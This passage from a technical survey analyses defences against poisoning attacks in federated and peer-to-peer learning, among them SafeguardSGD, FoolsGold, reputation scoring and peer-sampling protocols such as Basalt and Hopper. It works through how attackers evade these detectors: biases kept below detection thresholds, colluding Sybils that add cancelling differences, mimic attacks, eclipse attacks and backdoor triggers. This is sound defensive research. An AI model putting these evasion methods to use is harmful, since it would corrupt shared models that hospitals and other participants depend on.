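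The method failed on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a simple attack that made it remove most of the honest contributors, diverge or settle on a very poor model. Their replacement, SafeguardSGD, adds up each contributor's gradients over a short window and a long one. In each window, the server looks for a contributor whose total lies within a set distance of more than half of the others. It uses that total as the centre and removes anyone whose total is more than twice the set distance from it.

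They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors, four of them malicious. Training with honest gradients alone gave an accuracy of 91.7 per cent. Zeno, in the last column, scores each update on a small sample of data.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A Little Is Enough, $z=0.3$ | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 33.4% |
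| Sign flipping | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 12.5% | 74.5% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 33.4% |

Krum's guarantee covers three attackers out of ten but not four, and even with three, Krum reached only 22.4 per cent against *A Little Is Enough*. In another test, a malicious contributor behaved honestly for the first half-pass over the data and then attacked. Its distance from the centre then grew in proportion to time, while an honest contributor's grew with the square root of time, so the server soon caught it.

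Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table against their own method. The server caught none of the attackers when they scaled their reversed gradients by 0.6, and sometimes caught them at 0.7. The undetected attack lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and about eight on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 60 per cent compared with 68 under weaker attacks. One reason for the modest loss is that six honest gradients and four reversed ones at 0.6 still average to 36 per cent of the honest gradient, so training slows but continues in the right direction. An attacker that pushed sideways, just below the detection limit, might do more harm, but the tests did not include one.

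The limits are hard to set. Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose them for their experiments by first running the task on an honest contributor, which an operator may be unable to do. Karimireddy and colleagues also object to the assumption that the noise in honest updates has a fixed maximum, since this excludes even the normal distribution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues answer that almost the same result holds if very large errors are sufficiently rare. This condition covers normally distributed noise but not the long-tailed noise common in language tasks.

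The server may permanently remove a contributor by mistake, so SafeguardSGD can readmit everyone at the end of each long window. This helps contributors that failed temporarily, but it also resets how much an attacker can add without being removed. With a limit of four standard errors and a reset every 1,000 rounds, an attacker can add up to $126\sigma$ in each window, or about $1{,}260\sigma$ over 10,000 rounds, compared with $400\sigma$ without resets. With resets, the drift grows in proportion to the length of training, as it does under a memoryless rule, but more slowly.

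### Predicting a contributor's next update

FLDetector compares each contributor with its own past. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), it predicts a contributor's model from earlier ones and flags the contributor if the two differ greatly over several rounds. The prediction works much like the one in FedRecover:

$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H^t(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

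Here $H^t$ estimates how gradients change as the model changes. The server averages the prediction errors over recent rounds and separates contributors into two clusters. If the clusters are distinct enough, it removes the one with the larger errors.

FLDetector works against attackers whose updates change erratically, but it misses a constant bias. If a contributor adds $b$ to every gradient, $b$ appears in both the new update and the prediction made from the previous one, so it cancels out and the prediction error is the same as for an honest contributor. A cumulative total of the contributor's updates would expose this attack. PoisonedFL, which uses a fixed direction, raised the model's error to 90 per cent on MNIST despite FLDetector.

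*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately when contributors had different data. The paper's own method, FLForensics, starts only after the finished model is in use and someone finds an input it gets wrong. It then uses stored checkpoints to trace which contributors caused the error. In the paper's tests, it identified malicious contributors almost perfectly.

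*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* also finds that existing detectors often mistake honest contributors for malicious ones, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. It proposes SafeFL, in which the server generates a dataset during training to help distinguish honest contributors from malicious ones. Detection therefore doesn't rely on the updates alone, but it does depend on whether the generated data reveal the attacker's chosen behaviour.

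### Reputation scores and sudden changes

Instead of removing a contributor, a server can give it less weight. *ByGARS* (2020) keeps a score $q_i$ for each contributor and updates it by comparing the contributor's gradient $h_i$ with a gradient $\nabla L$ that the server computes on its own data:

$$q_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,q_i^t + \alpha\,h_i^t\cdot\nabla L(w_t)$$

The server then multiplies each gradient by its score and adds up the results. A contributor that always reverses its gradient gets a negative score, which restores the gradient's original direction. The method can therefore use updates from malicious contributors that behave predictably, and it does not need an honest majority.

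An attacker can defeat this scoring by adding a bias at right angles to the server's gradient. The dot product does not change, so the attacker scores as high as an honest contributor. The attacker can also earn a good score first and then misuse it. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and gradients of constant length, a contributor with a full score could reverse its gradient for about 69 rounds before the score fell to zero. Other reputation schemes replace server data with statistics that contributors report about themselves, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a malicious contributor can lie about these.

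Sequential change detection deals better with a contributor that turns malicious late. A plain total would respond slowly, because it includes the noise from all the honest rounds. After 1,000 honest rounds, a bias of $0.34\sigma$ would take about 450 more rounds to reach four standard errors, instead of 140. The cumulative-sum test, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, discards old evidence of good behaviour:

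$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}+y_t-0.17)$$

Here $y_t$ is the contributor's deviation in a suspected direction, divided by $\sigma$, and 0.17 is half the bias that the server is set to detect. By a standard approximation, an alarm threshold of $C_t = 31$ produces about one false alarm per million rounds for an honest contributor. It detects a bias of $0.34\sigma$ about 170 rounds after the bias begins, however long the contributor was honest beforehand.

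The server has to choose the direction and size of the bias in advance. If an attacker's bias stays well below $0.17\sigma$, $C_t$ falls back towards zero on average, so the attack can continue for a very long time. Testing many directions would help, but each extra test adds false alarms.

### Changing identities, unusual data and hidden updates

These methods all require repeated updates from the same contributor. If a project selects 1,000 of a million phones per round for 10,000 rounds, each phone takes part about ten times. With a detection threshold of four standard errors, ten updates reveal only a bias above about $1.26\sigma$, which the server might have noticed without using past updates. Past updates are far more useful when the contributors are ten hospitals that take part in every round.

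A new identity starts with a clean record. An attacker who wants ten active contributors and replaces each after 100 rounds would use 1,000 identities in a 10,000-round project. *Fake or Compromised?* gives a price of about a dollar per identity, so this would cost around 1,000 dollars. A server can give newcomers little weight for their first few hundred rounds, but then honest newcomers also contribute little.

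The attacker can also keep its identities and have them take turns. If one of ten identities attacks in each round while the other nine behave honestly, the total push is the same as from one contributor that attacks constantly. Each identity's average bias falls to a tenth, so detecting any one of them takes a hundred times as many rounds, or about 14,000 instead of 140. SafeguardSGD tolerated honest and malicious contributors swapping identities every six passes over the data, but its proof requires the malicious group to stay the same within each window.

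The hardest problem is that an honest contributor with unusual data also has a steady bias. If its average gradient differs from everyone else's by $0.34\sigma$, a cumulative test will flag it after the same 140 rounds. Longer records make this more certain because they average out random noise but not the real difference. The proofs by Alistarh et al., Allen-Zhu et al. and Karimireddy et al. avoid the problem by assuming that every honest contributor draws from the same data.

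Comparing a contributor only with its own past updates would avoid flagging a hospital just because its patients are unusual, as long as its data stay the same. A new scanner or a different group of patients could still trigger an alarm. If an attacker has sent biased updates since the first round, its later ones look normal because they match its earlier ones. Adding a comparison with other contributors would catch more attackers, but it would also exclude honest contributors whose data are unusual or have changed.

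Secure aggregation rules out most of these methods, because the server cannot keep a record of updates it never sees. Momentum still works, since contributors compute it themselves. Karimireddy and colleagues say that a single step of centred clipping is also compatible with secure aggregation. Every contributor knows the clipping centre, so each can clip its own update before masking it. A malicious contributor would skip this step unless the system required proof of the update's size. ROP would pass that check too, because it can damage the model without exceeding $\tau$.

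## Detecting colluding contributors by the similarity of their updates

A server that looks for steady deviations cannot easily tell an attacker from an honest contributor with unusual data. Some defences therefore distrust contributors whose updates are too similar. Honest contributors hold different data, so they push the model in different directions, while one attacker's Sybils push it in the same direction. Contributor diversity here means how much updates differ between contributors. This approach does not need an honest majority, because adding Sybils also creates more similar pairs for the server to find.

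### How FoolsGold sets each contributor's weight

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, proposed a defence of this kind called FoolsGold. The server first adds up everything each contributor has sent:

$$H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$$

Two Sybils' updates can differ in any one round because they train on random batches, but their sums converge on the attacker's goal. The server then calculates the cosine $s_{ij}$ between every pair of sums and records each contributor's highest similarity to anyone else:

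$$v_i = \max_{j \ne i} s_{ij}$$

The server can also give more weight to parameters with large values in the model's final layer. This stops Sybils from making themselves look different by changing parameters that hardly affect predictions.

An honest contributor may resemble the Sybils because it holds real examples of the class they are attacking. FoolsGold corrects for this by reducing its similarity to any contributor with a higher maximum:

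$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j} \quad\text{if } v_j > v_i$$

Each contributor then gets a provisional weight $\alpha_i = 1-\max_j s'_{ij}$. The server divides all of these by the largest one, so at least one contributor keeps its full weight, and applies a final formula:

$$\text{weight}_i = \kappa\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right]$$

It sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the value Fung and colleagues used, a contributor gets no weight if its rescaled $\alpha_i$ is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62.

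Suppose there are three honest contributors, A, B and C, and two identical copies of one attacker. The updates from A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and those from the other honest pairs have 0.1. C holds examples of the targeted class, so its update has a similarity of 0.6 to each copy's update, compared with 0.1 for B and 0 for A.

| Contributor | Highest similarity | After correction | Rescaled $\alpha$ | Final weight | Final weight without correction |
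|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Each copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the correction, C would lose almost three quarters of its influence. The copies get no correction because both have the same maximum.

### What FoolsGold stopped

Fung and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST digits, photographs of ten people from VGGFace2, network-intrusion records in 23 classes, and 1,500 Amazon reviews in 50 classes. There were as many honest contributors as classes, and in the basic tests each held data from a single class. The Sybils tried to make the model misclassify examples of one class as another.

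In one MNIST test, up to nine Sybils labelled 1s as 7s. Only one of the ten honest contributors held any 1s, so plain averaging began to fail once there was more than one Sybil. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even though the server knew the exact number of Sybils, because it discarded the varied honest updates and kept the similar malicious ones. FoolsGold withstood nine Sybils, and also 990 Sybils against ten honest contributors. The final formula was essential against the 990, because if each had kept just 1 per cent of its weight, together they would have had about as much influence as all the honest contributors.

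Fung and colleagues then tested FoolsGold without its record of past updates, using five Sybils and ten honest contributors. They varied how much the contributors' data overlapped, in 25 combinations. The attack succeeded 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time on MNIST and at most about 1 per cent on VGGFace2. In a separate test with very noisy updates, FoolsGold stopped the attack only when it used the record.

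FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because a lone attacker has no accomplice whose updates resemble its own. On the network-intrusion data, it penalised an honest contributor whose updates happened to resemble the attacker's. Adding Multi-Krum stopped a lone attacker that sent one large update, but neither defence would have much to detect if a lone attacker sent small biased updates, which is a serious gap in a small group of hospitals.

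### Honest contributors with similar data

FoolsGold can also exclude honest contributors that resemble each other. Suppose four of them have the same kind of data, and the cosine similarity of their updates is 0.90 for every pair except the last two contributors, whose similarity is 0.97. Their provisional weights are 0.10, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.03. Rescaling turns the small difference in similarity into weights of 1 and 0.3. Since 0.3 is below the cut-off, FoolsGold ignores the last two contributors and gives the first two full weight.

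*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) reports tests on MNIST with 100 contributors, of whom between 5 and 50 per cent were malicious and relabelled one digit as another. When contributors had similar data, FoolsGold penalised honest ones and accuracy dropped substantially. When their data differed, Krum let the attack succeed 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and a clustering defence based on PCA could no longer separate honest contributors from malicious ones.

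How much FoolsGold lowers accuracy probably depends on the test. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) trained models with no attackers and with contributors who had similar data, and FoolsGold's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of plain averaging's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Purchase shopping records. Losing a few contributors matters little when the rest have the same kind of data, but it matters much more if two hospitals are the only ones that treat a rare disease. Their updates would resemble each other and nobody else's, so FoolsGold could exclude both, and the model would then learn nothing about the disease.

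Awan and colleagues designed their own defence, also called CONTRA, to work with both similar and varied data. It uses cosine similarity to judge contributors in every round, then raises or lowers each one's reputation score based on their record. They report that it cut the attack's success rate by 70 per cent and the loss of accuracy by 50 per cent compared with an earlier leading defence. Both figures are relative, so the remaining risk depends on how well the earlier defence did. For example, a 70 per cent reduction could be a fall from 50 to 15 per cent or from 10 to 3 per cent.

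CosDefense, from *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, compares the last layer of each contributor's update with that of the shared model, instead of comparing every pair of updates, and removes contributors whose similarity is far above average. Clustering defences such as FLAME are based on the opposite assumption to FoolsGold's and accept the largest group of similar updates, even if they all come from Sybils.

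### Making colluding updates differ

An attacker that knows about the similarity check can add differences that cancel out when the server combines the updates. Let $a$ be the harmful change and $\zeta$ a change at right angles to it. One Sybil sends $a+\zeta$ and the other sends $a-\zeta$. Their sum is still $2a$, but their cosine is

$$\frac{\|a\|^2-\|\zeta\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|\zeta\|^2}$$

If $a$ and $\zeta$ are equally long, the cosine is zero. Summing past updates does not help if the attacker uses the same $\zeta$ in every round, because the sums then have the same cosine as the individual updates.

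When Fung and colleagues tried this attack with five Sybils on MNIST, it defeated FoolsGold if the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important 10 per cent or fewer, because the attacker had put the added differences into unimportant parameters. When the server compared only 1 per cent, however, honest contributors also began to look like colluders.

A limit on similarity does restrict what Sybils can do together, but not by much. Suppose each of $k$ Sybils sends an update of the maximum length $\tau$, and no two may have a cosine above $s$. Their combined push is then at most

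$$\tau\sqrt{k+k(k-1)s}$$

compared with $k\tau$ if they all sent the same update. With $s = 0.38$, two Sybils keep up to 83 per cent of their full push, ten keep 66 per cent, and a very large group keeps about 62 per cent. The drift can still grow in every round. A limit of zero would be far more effective, because 100 Sybils could then push only as hard as ten identical ones. But honest contributors working on the same task usually agree to some extent, so such a strict limit would exclude many of them.

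Sybils can also calculate how similar their updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is below a chosen threshold. In a test with two Sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold detected them when the threshold was above 0.27. A lower threshold let them avoid detection but made them attack less often. If they attacked a quarter of the time, the attacker needed four Sybils to match the influence of one honest contributor. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough Sybils can defeat FoolsGold this way, though the attacker would have to guess how many are needed.

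### Copying an honest contributor

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, all the malicious contributors copy the same honest one. Every update they send is one that an honest contributor really produced, so nothing in its content is suspicious. The harm comes from counting that contributor's data several times. With 20 honest contributors and five copies, the plain average becomes

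$$\bar{g}+\frac{5}{25}\,(g_*-\bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the honest average and $g_*$ the copied update. The copied contributor's weight rises from 5 to 24 per cent. If its data differ from everyone else's, $g_*-\bar{g}$ points in much the same direction in every round and the bias accumulates. If everyone has the same kind of data, the difference is only noise and largely cancels out.

The experiments matched this. When contributors had similar data, accuracy on MNIST was between 90 and 93 per cent under all five aggregation rules. Krum and the coordinate-wise median lost much of their accuracy only when contributors' data differed, and even then centred clipping reached 91.5 per cent.

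Attackers can make the attack stronger by choosing their target well. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), they copy an honest outlier that has many other honest updates close to it. This mimic attack was often the most damaging of the five compared, even when the server used bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. Allouah and colleagues point out that bucketing does not always make updates more alike, because a random shuffle may group contributors with similar data together, and the group averages then differ as much as the original updates did.

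If Sybils copied an honest contributor's updates, FoolsGold would detect the match but could not identify the original. The updates would all have a cosine similarity of 1, so its formula would reduce the honest contributor's weight to zero along with the Sybils'. An attacker could use this to exclude a chosen contributor with a single Sybil. If only that contributor had examples of a particular class, the model would never learn the class. The attacker would need to see the target's updates, which is easier in peer-to-peer training.

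### Spreading malicious users across a network

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures*, made malicious users differ for another reason. In their system, each user's device trains its own recommendation model and exchanges gradients with the 50 users whose models are most similar. A group of malicious users with the same tastes would reach only people who share those tastes. The attacker therefore trains each malicious user's private profile $u_i$ with a term that rewards distance from the others:

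$$L_i = L_i^{\text{local}}-\lambda\sum_k \|u_i-u_k\|$$

Each malicious user then sends its neighbours gradients that push the chosen items up the neighbours' recommendation lists. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a chosen item appeared in the top 20 recommendations of users who had not already rated it. Without an attack, the rate was 0 per cent. With 1 per cent of users malicious, it reached 86 per cent on a film dataset and 92 per cent on a music dataset, compared with 15 and 3 per cent for the best older attack. The quality of other recommendations hardly changed. Removing the diversity term weakened the attack.

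The experiments did not include a similarity check, so they do not show that the attack would evade one. The term spreads out the private profiles, but neighbours see only gradients, and the gradients for the promoted items might still look alike. However, a device can compare only what its own neighbours send. If malicious users were spread at random, only about 9 per cent of users with 50 neighbours would have two or more malicious ones, so most would have no suspicious pair to find. SybilWall, discussed with the peer-selection methods in the next section, deals with this setting.

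### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for attackers that share a goal but never exchange information. Malware could, for example, infect many phones and give each one the same instructions. Each infected phone first trains its local model $\phi_b$ honestly, then sends

$$\phi_{\text{mal}} = \phi_b-\mu\,\frac{\phi_b}{\|\phi_b\|}$$

This moves every parameter towards zero in proportion to its size. To choose the distance $\mu$, the phone measures how much each parameter of the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it adds the median change to four times the typical deviation from that median, then sets $\mu$ to the norm of the resulting vector. This keeps the malicious model within a range that looks normal for recent rounds.

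The phones all start the round from the same shared model, so the direction towards zero is almost the same for each of them, and their updates look alike even if the phones do not communicate. In principle, FoolsGold could detect this similarity. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20 per cent of contributors were malicious. HAR contains movement data from 30 people's phones. In the EMNIST test, the model learned to recognise handwritten characters, and the server picked 500 of 50,000 contributors per round.

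| Dataset | XFED against FoolsGold | PoisonedFL against FoolsGold | XFED against FLAME | XFED against FLTrust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Purchase | 56.0 | 3.0 | 52.9 | 8.8 |
| MNIST | 36.1 | 3.4 | 79.2 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.6 | 10.6 | 67.5 | 8.8 |
| HAR | 6.8 | 2.8 | 56.2 | 1.8 |
| EMNIST | 10.1 | 8.6 | 68.0 | 1.8 |

FoolsGold largely stopped PoisonedFL, whose fake contributors all push in one fixed direction. FoolsGold's results against XFED varied widely. Only the HAR data differed naturally between contributors, and FoolsGold did well there. Where everyone had similar data, honest updates probably resembled one another too, which would make the attackers harder to detect. But this cannot fully explain the results, because FoolsGold also did fairly well on EMNIST. When Mouri and colleagues made the MNIST data increasingly uneven, XFED's effect stayed roughly the same.

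Unexpectedly, FoolsGold performed poorly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and got worse again when their share was high. FLTrust was the most reliable defence, but on Purchase, making the server's own data increasingly unbalanced reduced accuracy from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent even without an attack.

### When similarity is evidence of collusion

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the data. Suppose each honest update has three parts at right angles to one another: a part of length $G$ that all contributors share, a part of length $H$ that reflects the contributor's own data, and random noise of length $N$ that changes every round. After $T$ rounds, the cosine between two honest contributors' summed updates is about

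$$\frac{G^2}{G^2+H^2+N^2/T}$$

Malicious contributors add the same harmful bias of length $P$, which makes their updates more alike. The table uses $G = 1$, $N = 3$ and $P = 0.5$. $H$ is 2 when contributors have different kinds of data and 0 when they have the same kind. Sybils that train on one dataset also share the part of length $H$.

| Pair of contributors | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
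|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest, same kind of data | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Honest, different data | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Sybils that share one dataset | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Compromised contributors with different data | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Sybils that share a dataset stand out clearly after ten rounds if honest contributors have different data, and a longer record of updates strengthens the evidence. But if honest contributors have the same kind of data, a longer record also makes them look like colluders, because it averages out the noise that made their updates differ. FoolsGold's good results on overlapping data came from the version that did not use past updates, so they do not rule out this problem.

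High similarity between two updates is good evidence of collusion only if no two honest contributors have data alike enough to produce it. Even in a varied group, two clinics in one town or two phones in one household may have nearly the same data. An operator could estimate the normal range of similarity from contributors whose identities it has verified, provided that they include such pairs. Exact copies are suspicious however similar the data, because random batches should make honest contributors' updates differ at least slightly, but the match does not show who copied whom.

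Low similarity does not show that contributors are independent. The compromised contributors in the last row work together, yet after 100 rounds their cosine is only 0.23, compared with 0.20 for honest contributors with different data. If FoolsGold did not rescale the weights, it would remove them at a cosine of 0.62. To reach that value, their harmful bias would have to be about 2.4 times as long as the part that all honest updates share, and a gradual attack uses a much smaller bias.

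## Choosing peers so that no attacker is over-represented

Colluding contributors can make their updates look unrelated, so it also helps to control whose updates are used. Contributor diversity here means that the selected contributors are independent of one another. It matters most in training without a server, where a peer combines only the models its neighbours send. If one attacker controls most of those neighbours, it can control the result of a coordinate-wise median, even with only a small share of the whole network.

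Suppose a peer picks 15 new neighbours at random in every round, and a fraction $p$ of a large network is malicious. The probability that at least eight of the 15 are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

With an attacker share of 10 per cent, the probability that an honest peer faces a malicious majority is about 0.00003 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability of this happening to the peer at least once is about 0.3. In a network with 1,000 honest peers, one of them faces a malicious majority about every 30 rounds. With an attacker share of 20 per cent, the probability is about 0.004 per round, so each peer can expect a malicious majority about every 240 rounds.

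A peer that keeps the same neighbours takes this risk only once, but if it is unlucky, the attacker controls it for the whole of training. Changing neighbours gives honest peers a chance to repair the damage. However, gradual poisoning doesn't need a majority of malicious neighbours, and when 10 per cent of peers are malicious, 79 per cent of rounds include at least one malicious neighbour.

### How attackers get more than their share

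These figures assume that selection is random, but in practice no peer has a complete list of the peers in the network. Each keeps a short list of identifiers, called its view, and updates it by asking other peers for theirs. A malicious peer can answer with a list that contains only the attacker's identifiers.

This bias compounds quickly. Suppose every peer replaces its view with one from a random peer in its current view. An entry in the new view is honest only if the peer that supplied it was honest and had an honest entry to pass on. If $h_t$ is the honest share of views, then

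$$h_{t+1}=h_t^2$$

The honest share falls from 90 per cent to 81, 66, 43, 19 and then 3 per cent. A peer whose view contains only malicious identifiers is cut off from the honest network, which researchers call an eclipse attack. If registration is open, the attacker can also start with a larger share by creating Sybils.

In a fixed network, the attacker can instead take over well-connected peers. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, tested this in a network of 60 peers with an average of 12 links each. The three malicious peers added a trigger to half of their training images and multiplied their updates by ten. When the models were 90 to 93 per cent accurate on handwritten digits, the backdoor generally worked about twice as often from central positions as from random ones. At 97 per cent accuracy, the attack was highly successful from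 either, so a central position made it faster but was not necessary for it to succeed.

Three peers with 12 links each can reach at most 36 of the 57 honest peers directly. Since the success rate is an average over all the peers' models, honest peers must also have passed on the backdoor. An attacker that could see only a fifth of the network reached a final success rate of 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for one that could see all of it. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable.

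### Brahms and Basalt

Peer-sampling protocols try to keep each peer's view close to a random sample of the network even when some peers send false information. Many build on Brahms, which Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues published in 2008. In each round, a peer sends its own identifier to some of the peers in its view and asks others for their views. It then builds a new view from the identifiers other peers sent it, identifiers from the views it requested, and a sample of all the identifiers it has seen so far.

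To keep this long-term sample fair, the peer uses a set of random hash functions, which turn each identifier into a number. For each function, it keeps the identifier with the lowest number. Sending the same identifier repeatedly does not change its number, so flooding does not help the attacker influence this sample once the peer has seen enough honest identifiers. Brahms also assumes a limit on how fast peers can send messages, for instance by requiring them to solve a puzzle for each one. A peer that receives more identifiers than expected leaves its view unchanged for that round.

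The other two sources remain exposed. In *AUPE*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026) simulated 10,000 peers, each with a view of 160 identifiers, a third from each source. Under Brahms, 77 per cent of the identifiers in honest peers' views were malicious when 26 per cent of peers were malicious.

Basalt applies the hashing idea to the whole view. Each place in the view has its own random seed and keeps the identifier that ranks lowest for that seed. Peers regularly exchange views to find better matches, and from time to time they use an entry as a sample and give its place a new seed. *BASALT* (Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) also added a preference for diverse internet addresses. The ranking compares the first 8 bits of the address, then the first 16, then the first 24, and finally the whole address. An attacker that owns a million neighbouring addresses therefore gets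 little more influence than one that owns a single address.

The Basalt paper considers an attack by the largest internet provider, with about 106 million addresses, against 1,000 honest peers. The provider would supply more than 99.99 per cent of samples under uniform sampling, compared with 21 per cent under Basalt's ranking. In a live test on a cryptocurrency network, 100 peers added for the experiment, all in one address block, made up 18.8 per cent of the network but only 1.13 per cent of Basalt's samples.

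The preference does not help against a botnet, a group of hijacked computers whose addresses are as scattered as those of honest peers. It also makes honest peers that share an address block less likely to be selected. This hardly matters for a cryptocurrency, but in joint training, a hospital group or university with unusual data could lose influence because its machines have similar addresses.

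Auvolat and colleagues also worked out where the malicious share of views, $B$, settles if the attacker floods every peer with all its identifiers:

$$(1-B)(B-f)=\frac{\rho f(1-f)n}{2v^2}$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's share under ideal sampling, $n$ the number of peers, $v$ the size of a view and $\rho$ the number of samples a peer takes per time step. With $f = 0.1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $v = 160$ and $\rho = 1$, the equation has two solutions, 12 and 98 per cent. Views whose share of malicious identifiers starts below 98 per cent settle at 12 per cent, while those that start above 98 per cent fill up with malicious identifiers.

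For $f = 0.24$, the solutions are 29 and 95 per cent, so Basalt should still work fairly well. But in the simulations by Mukam and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of view entries were malicious once the attacker's share exceeded 24 per cent. The starting conditions may explain the difference. If each peer begins with 160 random identifiers, about 122 are honest. A flood of all 2,400 malicious identifiers would then raise the malicious share to just over 95 per cent, about the level beyond which Basalt cannot recover. A longer list of known peers at the start would make this less likely.

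### Counting how often each identifier appears

AUPE, which dates from 2024, adds a correction to Brahms. Each peer counts how often it has received every identifier. When identifier $j$ arrives again, the peer adds it to a pool of candidates with probability

$$p_j=\frac{\min_i \Phi_i}{\Phi_j}$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the count for $j$. If the rarest identifier has arrived 10 times and a malicious one 100 times, the malicious one has only a one-in-ten chance each time it arrives, which cancels its advantage. With 26 per cent of peers malicious, this reduced the malicious share of views from 77 to 46 per cent.

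Mukam and colleagues describe the full protocol's resilience at that attacker share as near-perfect, but it requires some trusted peers that have secure hardware and combine their counts. With 30 per cent of peers malicious and another 10 per cent trusted, the malicious share of views was 20 per cent lower than with Brahms. This advantage disappeared when the attacker controlled 40 per cent of peers.

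An attacker can also defeat the counts by waiting. Suppose every identifier has arrived 10,000 times when the attacker starts sending its own ten times as often as honest ones. If honest identifiers arrive once per round, the malicious ones have counts only 9 per cent higher after 100 rounds. The peer therefore barely reduces their chances of being chosen, even though they now dominate what it receives. An attacker can exploit a good reputation score in the same way.

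Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, tested this delayed attack on a network of 1,000 peers with views of 20 identifiers. With 20 per cent of peers malicious, the malicious share of views under AUPE jumped to about 68 per cent when the attack began after 10,000 rounds. Their new protocol, Hopper, stores approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory and halves them all when it runs short of space, so older observations count for less. Under Hopper, views settled within a few hundred rounds of the attack. The malicious share of views was then about 10, 26, 47 and 70 per cent when 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of peers were malicious.

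The next table shows what these results would mean for a peer that draws 15 neighbours independently from such views. The Brahms and AUPE figures come from the larger simulation without a delayed attack, so they are not directly comparable with Hopper's.

| Protocol | Attacker share | Malicious share of views | Chance of a malicious majority with ideal sampling | Chance with these views |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
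| Brahms | 26% | 77% | 2% | 99% |
| AUPE, no trusted peers | 26% | 46% | 2% | 38% |
| Hopper | 10% | 10% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Hopper | 20% | 26% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Hopper | 30% | 47% | 5% | 41% |
| Hopper | 40% | 70% | 21% | 95% |

A fairly small sampling bias can make a large difference. With Hopper and an attacker share of 20 per cent, attackers take up six percentage points more of the views than they should, which makes a malicious majority about five times as likely. At an attacker share of 30 per cent, a median would fail in about two rounds out of five.

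### Networks that elect hubs

Some networks deliberately turn a few peers into hubs because this spreads information faster. In the Elevator protocol, each peer connects to the peers whose identifiers appear most often in its neighbours' lists, so the same few peers soon become everyone's neighbours. The learning system HEAL uses such hubs to combine models, so a malicious hub could affect the whole network.

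*LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 peers with ten hubs. Malicious peers that recommended only one another began to take over the hubs when they made up 2 per cent of the network, and at 5 per cent they held all ten. LIFT counters this by replacing the hubs once, after 100 cycles. Every honest peer seeds the same random-number generator with the list of current hubs, so they all draw the same new hubs.

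With 5 per cent of peers malicious, an average of 0.34 hubs were malicious afterwards. At 10 per cent, the attackers returned and held about 40 per cent of the remaining hubs, although the paper describes LIFT as robust up to that share. At 15 per cent, they held 62 per cent.

The seed is another weakness, because attackers that control all ten hubs also control the list from which honest peers calculate it. With 50 malicious peers, an attacker could try groups of ten on its own computer before deciding which to promote. It would need about half a million tries on average to find a group whose seed gives it at least six of the ten new hubs, which is a quick search. Legheraba and colleagues did not test this attack. A seed that nobody can predict or influence would prevent it.

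### From better neighbours to a better model

The experiments on Basalt, AUPE, Hopper and LIFT measured who appears in views or becomes a hub, but none of them trained a model. In the Hopper paper, Mukam and colleagues leave measuring the effect on applications to future work. Better sampling should help, but how much it helps depends on the attack, the aggregation rule and how strongly honest data pull the model back.

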